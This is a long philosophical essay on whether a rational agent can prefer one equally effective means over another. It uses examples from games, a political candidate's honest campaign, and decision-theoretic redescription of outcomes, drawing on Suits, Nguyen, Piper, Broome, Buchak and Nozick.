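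The reply explains why a golfer alone on the course doesn't kick the ball into the cup, why she still looks for the best club the rules allow, and why lying about her score might get her the trophy but not the win. Suits says a player never has to choose between winning honestly and winning by cheating, because someone who cheats has stopped playing the game.

A political candidate does have to choose, because she still holds the office if she smears her way into it. If her end is to win by the rules, that isn't because of what "win" means. Another of Suits's stories is closer to her case. Professor Threat is about to murder Professor Snooze, who is asleep. A bystander could easily shoot Threat, but he is deeply committed to not killing, so he runs to grab the weapon instead and gets there too late. His end was to save Snooze *without killing anyone*. Suits thinks moral rules often figure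 in conduct this way, and he concludes that games are not the only activities in which the rules are part of the end.

Suits says that a person with a combined end like the bystander's fails utterly if she achieves one part without the other. If the candidate has such an end, an honest victory has utility 1 for her and every other outcome has utility 0, so a smear has an expected utility of 0 even if it is sure to win. This fits a candidate who would never smear. But a candidate who would switch to the smear if its chance of success were high enough must see some value in a dishonest victory. She has two separate ends, office and honesty, and gives up some of one for the other. She is more like the bystander in an earlier version of the story, who ignores a KEEP OFF THE GRASS sign to save Snooze from a man-eating plant.

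Either way, we can explain her choice by a richer end, and the same goes for the golfer. But this doesn't explain why anyone would want the golfer's end in the first place. Presumably nobody first wanted to get balls into distant holes with sticks and then chose golf as a way to do it. Suits says that people play games to use capacities that ordinary life gives them little or no chance to use, and he notes that a good golf swing is useless for anything else. So the golfer has her end because of what she will be doing while she pursues it.

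### Trying to win for the sake of trying

Hume noticed something similar about hunting. In the *Treatise*, he compares hunting to philosophy and says the pleasure of both comes from the activity, with its attention, difficulty and uncertainty. But a hunter also needs a quarry worth having. Hume says a rich man who loves to hunt partridges and pheasants gets no satisfaction from shooting crows and magpies, because they are not good to eat. The man doesn't need the meat. He would ignore ten times the profit in some other business, yet he is pleased to bring home half a dozen woodcocks after several hours of hunting. Hume thinks the birds' usefulness excites no real passion in him and only keeps his imagination engaged. He wants the birds while he is hunting them, but buying them from a poulterer would not satisfy him.

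C. Thi Nguyen built a theory of games around this kind of motive in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). In *Précis of Games*, he contrasts two kinds of player. An achievement player tries to win because she values winning or something that follows from it, such as prize money. A striving player tries to win because she values the struggle or something that follows from that, such as fitness. We ordinarily choose a means for the sake of an end, but a striving player chooses an end for the sake of the means she will use to pursue it.

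To show that striving players exist, Nguyen offers himself as an example in *Games and the art of agency*. He once took up racquetball with his spouse for their health and enjoyment. Suppose the two are evenly matched, and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. If he valued winning, he should accept. But even though he tries his hardest to win whenever he is on the court, it would make sense to refuse, because one-sided games would be no fun. He also mentions "stupid games" such as Twister, in which the best part is falling over. Falling on purpose isn't funny, so the players have to try to stay up.

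A defender of the classical view can easily explain all this. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Games*, a review of Nguyen's book, says in passing that the striving player's end is the struggle and that the win is merely a means to it. Nguyen accepts much of this. He says a player who steps back from the game can give a coherent chain of reasons: she makes this move in order to win, and she is trying to win in order to have fun. If he refuses the racquetball lessons, his preference is derived, because the lessons would spoil the games.

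But she can't keep the whole chain in mind while she plays. Nguyen describes a friend whose ten-year-old son was beating him at Monopoly. The boy enjoyed this so much that whenever his father was about to lose, the boy gave him some cash in order to bankrupt him again. A player who consulted her real purpose at every move would behave in much the same way. In a game of chess without a clock, she would put off checkmate to prolong the struggle, and she would worry about winning too quickly as well as about losing. To get the absorbing struggle she came for, she has to treat winning as something like a final end until the game is over. Nguyen calls this a disposable end. For example, nobody at the table wants green tokens before a new board game begins. The players then work hard to get them for a couple of hours, and afterwards they put them away in a plastic bag.

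Perhaps players acquire no new ends and only put their other ends out of mind for a while. Against this, Nguyen describes a host who proposes charades to liven up an awkward party. If the guests start to bicker, they can drop the game, and winning then seems pointless to them. If they had wanted to win all along, they would still want to, even though other concerns outweighed the desire. Elisabeth Camp thinks disposable ends are more common than this example suggests, since people regularly take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company. If Camp is right, the problem for the classical picture is worse, because an agent's ends will often change to suit the activities she wants to engage in.

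None of this amounts to a substantive preference over means, though. During the game, the player looks for the most effective move the rules allow, just as Russell would advise. Outside it, she picks a game for the struggle it will give her, and if two games would give her the same struggle, Nguyen's account supplies no reason to prefer either. Hume's hunter prefers hunting to shopping, even when both would get him six woodcocks, because hunting also gives him the chase, which he wants. It is a little odd to say that hunting "brings about" the chase, since the chase is the hunting itself and not a further effect of it, like a full bag.

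### Causing an end and constituting it

Aristotle is an early source for the idea that we deliberate only about means. In book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. The doctor takes that end for granted and considers how to reach it. If there seem to be several ways, the doctor looks for the easiest and finest. Ease is part of effectiveness, but fineness doesn't seem to be. A doctor who chose the finer of two equally easy cures would seem to have a preference over means.

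This reading depends heavily on one adverb. Some translators write "best" where others write "most finely", and "best" need not add anything to effectiveness. Aristotle also thinks that good people act for the sake of what is fine. If the doctor is a good person in this sense, acting finely is already one of his ends, so this is again a case of a richer end.

David Wiggins found something more useful in the same passage. In a 1970s paper on Aristotle's account of deliberation, he pointed out that the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" is closer to "things toward the end", and that it covers both what causes an end and what forms part of it. Suppose a woman wants a good holiday. Catching the train causes her to arrive at the seaside, while swimming before breakfast may be part of what a good holiday is for her. Wiggins thought that in cases like this the hard question is what would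 count as achieving the end. She may not know that she wants to swim until she has asked what a good holiday would be for her.

The political candidate could likewise learn more about her end by thinking about the means. If she wants only to hold office, the two campaigns are just different causes of the same result. But suppose she wants to earn the voters' trust. Campaigning honestly is part of earning it, and fooling everyone with a successful smear is not. The honest campaign then serves her end better, even if each campaign has a 65% chance of putting her in office. Playing one measure counts as a means to playing the whole sonata, so we should count constituting an end as a way of bringing it about. Her preference for honesty is then derived.

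*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) adds that means also depend on ends. It argues that it is a mistake to treat a means as a self-contained option that the agent might just as well have chosen for different reasons, and that the correct principle requires her to take the means for the sake of the end. This may well be right, but a candidate can run either campaign for the sake of office, so the principle doesn't settle which one she should prefer.

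If we allow that an act can serve an end by constituting it, we risk trivialising the classical view, because every act constitutes itself. If the candidate prefers the honest campaign for no further reason, we could say that this campaign is the most effective means to running an honest campaign.

### Reginald's paperwork

The philosopher Adrian Piper attacks this move in *Rationality and the structure of the self* (2013). She distinguishes our ordinary ends, which she calls object-ends, from meta-ends, which concern how we pursue them. Acting honestly, gracefully, or efficiently are all meta-ends, and Piper argues that efficiency has no special status among them. When someone discovers that what she is doing is inefficient, it remains an open question whether this will move her to stop.

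Piper's example is Reginald, a mole in a local bureaucracy whose assignment is to obstruct its work as much as possible. He decides to flood the office with useless paperwork. He could print the forms himself and hope that his staff will use them, but he instead persuades his superiors that the forms are useful, which is more efficient. Rehearsing his arguments would make him more persuasive, but it bores him, so he relies on his wits, knowing that he will forget some points and deliver the rest with less polish. Piper says that rationality does not require him to choose efficiency if he cares more about excitement or his personal style.

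An "efficiency expert" objects that Reginald *is* being efficient, because relying on his wit is an efficient way to avoid boredom and preserve his style. Piper asks how he efficiently achieves the end of relying on his wit, and the expert can only answer "by relying on it". She thinks the expert fails to distinguish an end that is a separate effect of the action, which the agent may achieve well or badly, from an "end" that merely redescribes the action. Every action achieves an end of the second kind, so calling an action efficient for achieving one is uninformative. Piper adds that if acting efficiently only means doing what one intended, the idea of maximising utility is vacuous.

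Reginald prefers to improvise both because rehearsing would bore him and because improvising is his style. The first motive gives him an ordinary derived preference, since he wants to avoid boredom and could do so in other ways, for example by rehearsing to music. The second is harder to classify. Suppose that rehearsing would be just as exciting as improvising and exactly as likely to succeed, and he still prefers to improvise because that is how he likes to do things. This is about as close as any of these cases comes to a substantive preference over means. Piper would call it an end concerning manner. That describes him accurately, but the end has no content beyond the way he acts in pursuing other ends, much like the candidate's wish to campaign honestly if she campaigns at all.

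Piper also considers a better defence of the classical view than the efficiency expert's, in which the agent puts all her ends into a single calculation, including ends about how she does things. Myrtle, for example, wants to live simply and also to get things done efficiently. Weaving her own cloth and growing her own vegetables would serve simplicity but take a lot of time, so she has to decide how much efficiency to give up. The calculation is not obviously vacuous, since she could fail to make it or get the balance wrong. On this version, Reginald no longer has to choose the best way of obstructing the bureaucracy, only what best serves everything he cares about. If that includes style, improvising may be the more effective means. Decision theorists do something similar formally when they include the means in the description of the outcome.

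### Roast pig

Myrtle could presumably list her ends before she began to weigh them. John Dewey doubted that people can value their ends in this way without looking at the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he borrows a story from the essayist Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with some pigs inside. Searching the ruins, the owners touch the pigs, burn their fingers and put them in their mouths to cool them. They like the taste so much that from then on they build houses, shut pigs inside and burn the houses down. Dewey argues that if an end had its value apart from the means, there would be nothing absurd about this, since it gets them the roast pork they want. The practice looks absurd only when we consider that it destroys a house each time and that they could roast the pork in other ways.

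This is a good argument against people who fix on one result and ignore the others, but not against the classical view, which ranks means partly by their drawbacks. A house is worth more to its owner than a dinner, and an oven would cook the pig without destroying the house, so the preference for the oven is derived. If an oven and a spit would produce equally good pork with the same drawbacks, nothing in the story gives the cook a reason to prefer either.

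Dewey could add that before the family know they will lose a house to get the pork, they may wish for it, but they can hardly have decided that it is worth pursuing. The classical theorist should grant that an agent can't decide which ends to pursue without some idea of the means, even if her liking for pork doesn't depend on how anyone cooks it. Dewey would also reject the idea of a fixed stock of final ends that the agent consults when she works out what she would have to give up. He held that an end, once reached, becomes a means to further ends. If that is true of everything, nothing is merely an end or merely a means, and it becomes hard to say what a *pure* means–end reasoner would be. This is a reason to doubt the classical theorist's categories, but not an example of a substantive preference over means.

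### Cakes and vague ends

What we want may remain vague even after we have considered the means. Tenenbaum (2023) claims in *Precis of rational powers in action* that all our ends are indeterminate, meaning we never specify every relevant aspect of them in advance. Someone who sets out to bake a cake has probably not decided exactly how good it must be or when it must be ready.

Suppose that after whipping the eggs, the baker stops to listen to the radio. One more millisecond of listening will make no difference to the cake, and she would rather listen than measure flour. But if she keeps acting on that preference, the eggs will turn to mush and there will be no cake. Tenenbaum thinks there is no ideal moment for her to stop, even if there seems to be one. At many moments she has clearly heard a reasonable amount and clearly has time to finish the cake. She acts rationally if she stops at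 any of them, even though at each one she would prefer to go on listening. She acts irrationally only if she lets all of them pass or stops much too soon. The rational ideal for her is therefore to aim for a good enough cake and enough radio, and she would have no better ideal if she were cleverer.

A decision theorist might tell her to specify her ends more fully, but Tenenbaum doubts that she could ever finish. His example is Mary, who prefers apples to pears but would sensibly take a passable pear over a rotten apple. If we say instead that she prefers fresh apples to pears, she may still choose a succulent pear over a dry, fresh apple. He says that for any description we give, someone can think of a case in which she would prefer the other fruit.

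If he is right, an agent's ends often do not rank the means to them. Suppose an electric mixer would have the cake ready by four, while whisking by hand would give a slightly better cake by five. The end of baking a cake may not settle which is preferable. The baker need not be indifferent either, since having the hand-whisked cake a minute earlier might still not make whisking by hand preferable. Like Sugden's Jane, she may have no preference. She can then whisk by hand without going against any ranking that her end supplies.

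But the two cakes differ in quality and in when they will be ready, so she may prefer one of the cakes, not the method of making it. To test for a substantive preference, we must suppose that the whisk and the mixer would produce the same cake at the same time with the same effort. The vagueness of her end then no longer matters, because both methods would satisfy it equally however she filled in the details. If she still wants to whisk by hand, Tenenbaum's argument doesn't explain why. Her end may have changed from having a cake to making one by hand.

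## Can a preference over means be rewritten as a preference over outcomes?

If the baker wants to make a cake by hand, not just have one, a decision theorist can list "a cake made by hand" and "a cake made with the mixer" as two different outcomes. Including the means in the description of the outcome is called redescription, and it makes a preference over means appear as a preference over outcomes. It is the standard defence of the classical theory against the objection that people care how they get what they want. It almost always works, and its critics mostly complain that it works too easily.

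### Honest and dishonest victories

Suppose we give the political candidate four outcomes instead of two: she wins or loses, either after an honest campaign or after a smear. Honesty adds an amount *d* to her utility whether she wins or loses. With the honest campaign at 60% and the smear at 70%:

EU(honest) = 0.60·(1 + d) + 0.40·d = 0.60 + d

EU(smear) = 0.70·1 + 0.30·0 = 0.70

She runs honestly when 0.60 + d exceeds 0.70, that is, when d is greater than 0.10. If she would be indifferent between running honestly and using the smear when the smear's chance of success was 78%, her d is 0.18. These preferences don't violate any axiom of expected utility theory.

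We can also use redescription to distinguish the candidate from a colleague who has no objection to smearing but would hate to owe her office to it. For the colleague, honesty adds an amount *w* only if she wins, so she runs honestly when 0.60·(1 + *w*) exceeds 0.70, which requires *w* to be above about 0.17. If *d* and *w* are both 0.05, both women smear in this race. But in a race where an honest campaign has a 6% chance of winning and a smear campaign has 7%, the candidate runs honestly, since 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 is more than 0.07. The colleague still smears, because an honest campaign is worth only 0.06·1.05 = 0.063 to her. So redescription can yield predictions, as long as each woman's utilities stay the same from one race to the next.

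### The best chair and the coin toss

The usual terms come from the economist Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A culmination outcome is the final result alone, while a comprehensive outcome also includes the process, in particular who did the choosing. Sen imagines arriving at a garden party and spotting the most comfortable chair. You would be delighted if the host made you sit in it, but left to choose for yourself, you would take a worse one. The culmination outcome "I have the best chair" is the same whether you grab the chair or the host insists, but the comprehensive outcomes differ. You may well rank being given the best chair above choosing a plain one, and choosing a plain one above grabbing the best. Sen thinks someone with this ranking may still be maximising.

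He had made a similar point about fruit in 1993, which Mamou (2018) retells in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. Your preferences seem circular. If "the big apple, leaving her the small one" is a different outcome from "the big apple, leaving her the orange", the circle disappears.

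In a better-known example, a mother cares about fairness rather than manners. The economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind in 1967 against John Harsanyi's argument that a society should rank its policies by expected utility, and Mark Machina gave the version with a mother in 1989. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she has one treat, which she can give to her daughter Abbie, give to her son Ben, or award by tossing a fair coin. She would slightly rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but she prefers the coin toss to both.

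If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", no utilities fit these preferences. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the two utilities, which cannot be higher than both. She breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's *independence* axiom. If you like X at least as much as Y, independence requires you to like a lottery between X and some third thing Z at least as much as the same lottery with Y in place of X. Here X and Z are both Ben's getting the treat, Y is Abbie's getting it, and the odds are even. The first lottery gives Ben the treat whatever happens, and the second is the coin toss. Since she prefers Ben to Abbie, independence requires her to like giving Ben the treat at least as much as tossing the coin, but she prefers the toss.

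The mother's preference differs slightly from the candidate's because her three options offer different prospects, so she doesn't violate the indifference condition. But if her only goal was for one of her children to have the treat, each option would be certain to achieve it, and she would be preferring one of three equally effective means.

We can redescribe Mother's problem by counting a treat won in a fair toss and a treat given by Mother's decision as different outcomes. Suppose handing the treat to Abbie has utility 0.5, handing it to Ben has utility 0.6, and fairness adds 0.3. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.9 = 0.85, which is higher than the utility of handing the treat to either child. Any fairness bonus above 0.05 would give the same ranking.

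In Machina's sequel to the example, Abbie wins the toss, and Ben objects that his mother has always preferred tossing a coin to giving Abbie the treat, so she ought to toss again. His mother can answer that he has had his chance. She ranked tossing above giving Abbie the treat unfairly, and giving it to her after a fair toss is a different outcome. This answer seems right, but a theorist who describes outcomes only by who gets the treat can't explain why.

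### What would count against the theory?

It is natural to suspect that a theorist who may describe outcomes this freely can explain anything. The argument that she can has three steps:

1. Describe each outcome so finely that it includes everything the agent does on the way to it.
2. Give utility 1 to every outcome in which the agent does what she would in fact do in each situation, and 0 to every other outcome.
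3. Her actual behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, and nothing she could have done would have had more.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it does. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the argument in terms of whole histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises him as saying that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. Formally, let π be a rule that fixes what the agent does at each point, given everything that has happened so far. Let u(h) = 1 if every action in history *h* is the one π prescribes, and u(h) = 0 otherwise. An agent that follows π is certain to get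 1, even if π is a rule for twitching.

Shah wanted to show that the theorems about expected utility do not, on their own, imply that an advanced AI system would pursue goals. His argument also matters for a theory of means. A utility function that favours histories with the right twitches can fit the behaviour of a twitching creature, but the creature isn't twitching *in order to* bring about such a history. If it still counts as maximising expected utility, we can't conclude that someone is a means–end reasoner just because some utility function fits her behaviour.

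*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that if we put no limits on what people may want, no behaviour by itself conflicts with the theory. But many respectable scientific theories also have no testable consequences until we add background assumptions. We can safely assume that players at a world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are, and on these assumptions some moves would not maximise expected utility. Similarly, if we learn from one race that the candidate's d is 0.12, we can predict that she will refuse to smear at 71% and agree at 73%. If she still refuses at 80%, either we were wrong about d or she has made a mistake.

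This is a good reply so long as the same outcomes turn up in more than one choice. In her handbook chapter, Buchak explains that if every outcome mentions the option the agent rejected, no outcome will appear in more than one of the choices she could face. Her preferences then can't conflict, because no two of them concern the same outcomes. We also can't distinguish someone who tries to maximise expected utility but makes mistakes from someone who has a different aim. And since many different sets of utilities will fit her choices, we learn very little about what she wants.

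Unlimited redescription has one exception, which the textbook sets as an exercise. You are deciding whether to bang your head against a wall. You want to avoid pain, which is worth 1 to you, but you want even more *not to maximise expected utility*, which is worth 2. If banging your head has the higher expected utility, then banging it gets you 0, because you are in pain and have maximised, while leaving it alone gets you 3. So banging it doesn't have the higher expected utility after all. If leaving it alone has the higher expected utility, then leaving it alone gets you 1 and banging it gets you 2, which is also a contradiction. The two can't tie either, because then both would count as maximising and you would prefer to avoid the pain. So no one can consistently write this attitude to their own way of choosing into the outcomes. But the contradiction arises because the attitude is to maximising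 itself, and the candidate's dislike of smears is not an attitude of that kind.

### Maurice stays at home

If we want the theory to exclude more than this, we have to say that some differences between outcomes don't count. John Broome thinks a Humean can't say this. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that some *sets* of preferences are irrational, and accepts two kinds of constraint. One is consistency, which includes transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must not prefer C to A. The other connects means with ends. If you prefer the result of A to the result of B, it is irrational to prefer B to A.

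Broome states this connection with the proviso that you have "no intrinsic preference between A and B". The candidate who prefers the honest campaign for its own sake has such a preference. She can therefore choose the honest campaign, with a 60% chance of winning, over the smear, with a 70% chance, without violating the Humean constraint as Broome states it. Without the proviso, the constraint would forbid her choice.

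Broome's main argument is about consistency. In his example, Maurice is offered two options at a time. He chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying home because he doesn't want to be a coward. His preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

Maurice can defend himself by redescription. Staying at home when the alternative was Rome is one thing, and staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering, which would be cowardly, is another. We then have four outcomes, and he ranks them in this order:

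home (turning down Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (turning down the mountains)

If we split one of the options according to what the person turned down, her preferences are not circular. But anyone with circular preferences could do the same. If we always allow the split, transitivity no longer excludes any set of choices.

As Mamou reconstructs the argument, Broome sees two ways to prevent this. We could count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them, a rule known as individuation by justifiers. Or we could let Maurice list as many outcomes as he likes but require him to be indifferent between some of them. Either way, we are saying that rationality forbids a particular preference, such as one between staying at home on one occasion and staying at home on the other, and a Humean can't say that. Broome concludes that she must either become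 an extreme Humean, who accepts that rationality allows any pattern of choices, or stop being a Humean.

Maurice can never choose between the two ways of staying at home, since one is available only when the alternative is Rome and the other only when it is mountaineering. Broome calls a preference between such options *non-practical*. If theorists may fill in non-practical preferences however they like, they can always make the rest of Maurice's preferences consistent. Consistency would then not be the real constraint that a moderate Humean may claim it is.

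James Dreier, a philosopher who defends moderate Humeanism, answers that the theorist is not free to fill them in, because there is a fact about what Maurice cares about. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering because of how it compares with staying at home. If Maurice has never noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed but sees nothing in the comparison that matters to him, he is irrational. Buchak states the resulting rule as follows: two outcomes count as different if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. Philip Pettit's rule is similar, except that the outcomes must differ in some *property* that the agent wants or wants to avoid, such as cowardice. Buchak points out that applying either rule requires knowing more about the agent's state of mind than applying Broome's does.

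Mamou thinks Dreier's test picks out the wrong people. To pass it, Maurice must be someone who would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, Rome to the mountains because she loves the city, and home to Rome because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as his. But the comparison that matters to her is between Rome and home, and we have no reason to think she would rather be at home than skiing, as the test requires, whatever she had turned down. We could repair the test by asking about every such comparison, but then people would have to consider a great many impossible choices to count as rational.

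Mamou's own answer to Broome is that decision theorists always start from a description of the problem that they take to include everything relevant. Maurice is inconsistent under the description with three outcomes but not under the one with four, and he can't claim that both are complete. Choosing the right description is a task for a separate theory of representation. The moderate Humean takes no stand on that choice, because she only adds consistency constraints to whatever description she has. This answers the charge that transitivity is empty, since transitivity rules out some preferences under each description. But Mamou admits that someone could bring a similar argument against the Humean at the earlier stage of choosing the description, and he doesn't try to answer it there.

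Dreier and Pettit measure Maurice against his own concerns, which is what a Humean ought to want. Their approach is open to anyone who thinks there are facts about what people care about beyond the facts about what they choose. Broome's argument is much harder to answer for theorists who define utility by choices, because no choice could reveal Maurice's attitude to the two ways of staying at home. Broome treats non-practical preferences as judgments about which option would be better, and a Humean who relies on that reading must admit that such a judgment might be wrong.

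The candidate is in a stronger position than Maurice. Her preferences were never circular, and most people would agree that it is rational to prefer an honest victory to a dishonest one. She could pass Broome's test as well as Dreier's and Pettit's. A candidate who preferred to win with posters printed on a Tuesday would pass Dreier's test but probably not Broome's.

### Outcomes that no act could produce

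In Savage's theory, a preference over means can't be rewritten as a preference over outcomes, because outcomes can't mention the act that leads to them. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* explains the reason for this restriction. For every outcome, the theory must include an act that yields it in every state of the world, as well as every mixture of such acts. If "won honestly" is an outcome, nobody could perform some of these acts.

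Von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility has the same problem. To find out how much the mother values handing the treat to Abbie, we would offer her a lottery between that outcome and another, such as handing it to Ben. But we have described both outcomes as ones in which no chance process decides who gets the treat. A lottery between them would use chance to produce a result that didn't come about by chance. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that this is logically impossible, and that we can hardly expect the mother to rank it against anything else. Yet the axioms require her to do so. The textbook considers this a real drawback of redescription, because we lose a popular definition of utility and a popular argument for maximising it.

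We can recover part of what we lose by using Jeffrey's framework, in which preferences are between propositions. In place of the impossible lottery, Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker use an "or". The mother can consider the news that *either Abbie or Ben gets the treat without a toss*, and this is perfectly consistent. For two outcomes *a* and *b* that can't both happen:

u(a or b) = [p(a)·u(a) + p(b)·u(b)] / [p(a) + p(b)]

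Suppose someone assigns utility 0.5 to handing the treat to Abbie and 0.6 to handing it to Ben, and thinks the two equally likely. The news that she will hand it to one of them then has utility 0.55, the same as an even lottery between the two, even though no lottery takes place. Bolker and Jeffrey proved that if someone's preferences between propositions satisfy certain axioms, we can represent those preferences with probabilities and utilities. Bolker and Jeffrey didn't restrict what the propositions may mention.

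Unless the agent's utilities are unbounded, more than one combination of probabilities and utilities will fit her preferences. She could also hardly show through her choices that she prefers one piece of news to another when each contains an "or".

### Refusing at any price

Some candidates would not smear an opponent no matter how much was at stake. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called this kind of restriction a side constraint. It limits what the agent may do in pursuit of her goals and is not itself a goal to weigh against them.

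Redescription with a finite d doesn't capture such a refusal. Let the office be worth W to the candidate instead of 1. An honest campaign is then worth 0.60·W + d and a smear 0.70·W, so she will smear whenever W is greater than 10·d. If d is 5, she will smear once the office is worth more than 50. Raising d only raises the price. (If we knew that the office could never be worth more than 1, any d above 1 would do, because even a smear that was certain to win could not make up for the lost honesty. The problem arises when the stakes have no upper limit.)

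The axiom that fails is *continuity*. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires that she find some lottery between A and C, with neither of them certain, exactly as good as B. Let A be an honest victory, B an honest defeat, and C a victory by smear. If the candidate would rather lose honestly than take any risk of smearing, no such lottery exists, because she prefers B to every lottery between A and C, even one with a 99.9999% chance of A.

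Few people are this strict about risk. A candidate who would never smear anyone herself may still hire a campaign manager, knowing there is a tiny chance that he will. If she treats that as a small chance of C, then her refusal isn't absolute, because she accepts some risk of C in exchange for other things she wants. If she thinks a smear by her manager is quite different from one of her own, we need to include that difference in the outcomes as well.

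A theorist can still represent the strict candidate, either by comparing her options first for honesty and only then for the chance of office, or by removing the smear from her options and choosing whichever of the rest gives her the best chance of office. The two methods can give different results. Suppose that one smear today would prevent a situation in which she would smear twice next month. If she wants as few smears as possible across her campaigns, she should smear today, but a side constraint forbids it. To capture the constraint by redescription, we would have to write "I smear someone *now*" into the outcomes, so that her later smears aren't weighed against today's.

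### A separate weight for what an act stands for

Nozick later proposed a way to give value to an act without touching the outcomes. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he suggested that an act may have *symbolic utility*, because it stands for something the agent values. Running an honest campaign might stand for being an honest person. He combined this with the two kinds of expected utility that are at odds in Newcomb's problem:

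DV(A) = W_c·CEU(A) + W_e·EEU(A) + W_s·SU(A)

DV is the act's decision value. CEU is its expected utility counting only what the act would cause, EEU is its expected utility in Jeffrey's sense, and SU is its symbolic utility. The three W's are the weights the agent gives to these three utilities.

In the candidate's case CEU and EEU are the same, because her campaign isn't a sign of anything it doesn't cause. Suppose their weights add up to 0.8, W_s is 0.2, and the smear has no symbolic utility. The honest campaign is then worth 0.8·0.60 + 0.2·SU and the smear 0.8·0.70, so she runs honestly if the symbolic utility of doing so is greater than 0.4. Redescription would give the same result for this choice if we set d to a quarter of SU.

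The two approaches differ if she tosses a coin to decide which campaign to run. On the redescribed theory, the toss gives her a half chance of honesty and is worth half of d. Nozick doubted that symbolic utility follows the expected value rule. Leaving one's honesty to a coin might stand for nothing admirable and so have no symbolic utility. His formula also keeps "holding office" as an outcome that either campaign could produce, so it avoids the impossible acts that redescription brings into Savage's theory.

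However, symbolic utility covers only one kind of concern. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions economists who likewise add a separate term for regret or risk, and objects that this doesn't generalise well, since people may care about many other things. And if we can assign symbolic utility however we like, we can again account for any choice.

### The whole prospect in every outcome

Fairness and honesty are at least features of what happens to someone, but risk is harder to assign to an outcome. Thoma's Cookie Monster can keep 40 cookies or toss a coin for 100 or nothing, and the riskiness belongs to the toss as a whole. The textbook approach would still include it in the description of the outcomes, for example as "nothing, having run an avoidable risk".

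Buchak argues against this rewriting in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In outline, she holds that a prospect has *global* features, such as how widely its possible results are spread or how bad the worst of them is. An agent can care about these features when deciding how to pursue her ends without any change in what she wants from the results themselves. To include these features in the outcomes, we would have to describe each outcome as part of its prospect.

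A short calculation shows how much this would let in. Take any ranking of prospects, however strange, and let V(g) be the number it gives to prospect *g*. Describe each result *x* of g as "x, as part of g", and give every one of these outcomes the utility V(g). Then:

EU(g) = p₁·V(g) + … + pₙ·V(g) = V(g)

So every ranking of prospects maximises expected utility. But we took the utilities from the ranking, so they can't explain it. If we ask why the Cookie Monster keeps its 40 cookies, the answer is only that it ranks keeping them higher.

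Some people who avoid risks surely want something more than the obvious results, such as freedom from regret, but this need not be true of everyone. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* observes that we can also conceive of an agent who cares only about money when she evaluates outcomes and is still cautious about prospects. Redescribing her outcomes to include such a desire would misreport what she wants.

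A defender of redescription can avoid the triviality by limiting which differences count. The weakest limit is that the outcomes must differ in fact. Buchak (2009), in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, discusses a surgeon operating on a man who is also a heinous murderer. The surgeon assigns different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives", although these are the same state of affairs. Under this limit, they count as one outcome. But the limit still allows outcomes to be distinguished by global features, since being part of one gamble is a different fact from being part of another.

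Broome's individuation by justifiers is stricter, because it treats two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The mother can still distinguish a child who had a fair chance from one who had none. "Nothing, as part of gamble g" is a separate outcome only if being part of g gives someone a reason to care. Buchak, drawing on Bermúdez, objects that we wanted decision theory to help us judge which preferences are rational, but we can't apply Broome's rule until we already know. This seems a serious objection if decision theory is our only guide to rationality, but less serious if we have other grounds for thinking that fairness matters and the day of the week doesn't.

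Pettit's rule allows a more modest limit, which is that a feature can be written into outcomes if it keeps roughly the same value from one choice to the next. The mother wants her children to have a fair chance, and she can want this when allocating treats, chores or the front seat of the car. If fairness has roughly the same value in each of these choices, we can find out what it is worth to her and predict what she will do. "Being part of gamble g" occurs only in gamble g, so knowing its value doesn't help us predict any other choice. By this standard, the candidate's honesty can be written into her outcomes, and so perhaps can running an avoidable risk, if the agent minds it in the same way each time.

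### Two candidates with the same d

Within these limits, redescription shows that someone who cares how she wins can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, at least in Jeffrey's version. Anyone who thinks the candidate should not prefer the honest campaign therefore can't argue that her preference is inconsistent. They need a further premise that the axioms don't supply, such as one of Broome's requirements of indifference.

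Redescription gives much less support to the claim that a pure means–end reasoner *cannot* have such a preference. The number d only compares an honest campaign with a smear, so it leaves open how much the candidate would value winning unopposed. One candidate might value an unopposed victory at 1, the same as a victory by smear, because she would miss the honest campaign. She would have some reason to seek out a contest just to fight it fairly, so honest campaigning is one of her ends in the ordinary sense. Another might value an unopposed victory at 1 + d, because she minds only smearing people. She cares about honesty only if she campaigns, which is why it was hard to call honesty one of her ends. In a choice between the two campaigns, both candidates have the same utilities and do the same thing. A theorist who writes "won honestly" into the outcome represents both preferences correctly,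 but he doesn't show that the second candidate's preference was never about means.

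## Do people choose differently when only the means differ?

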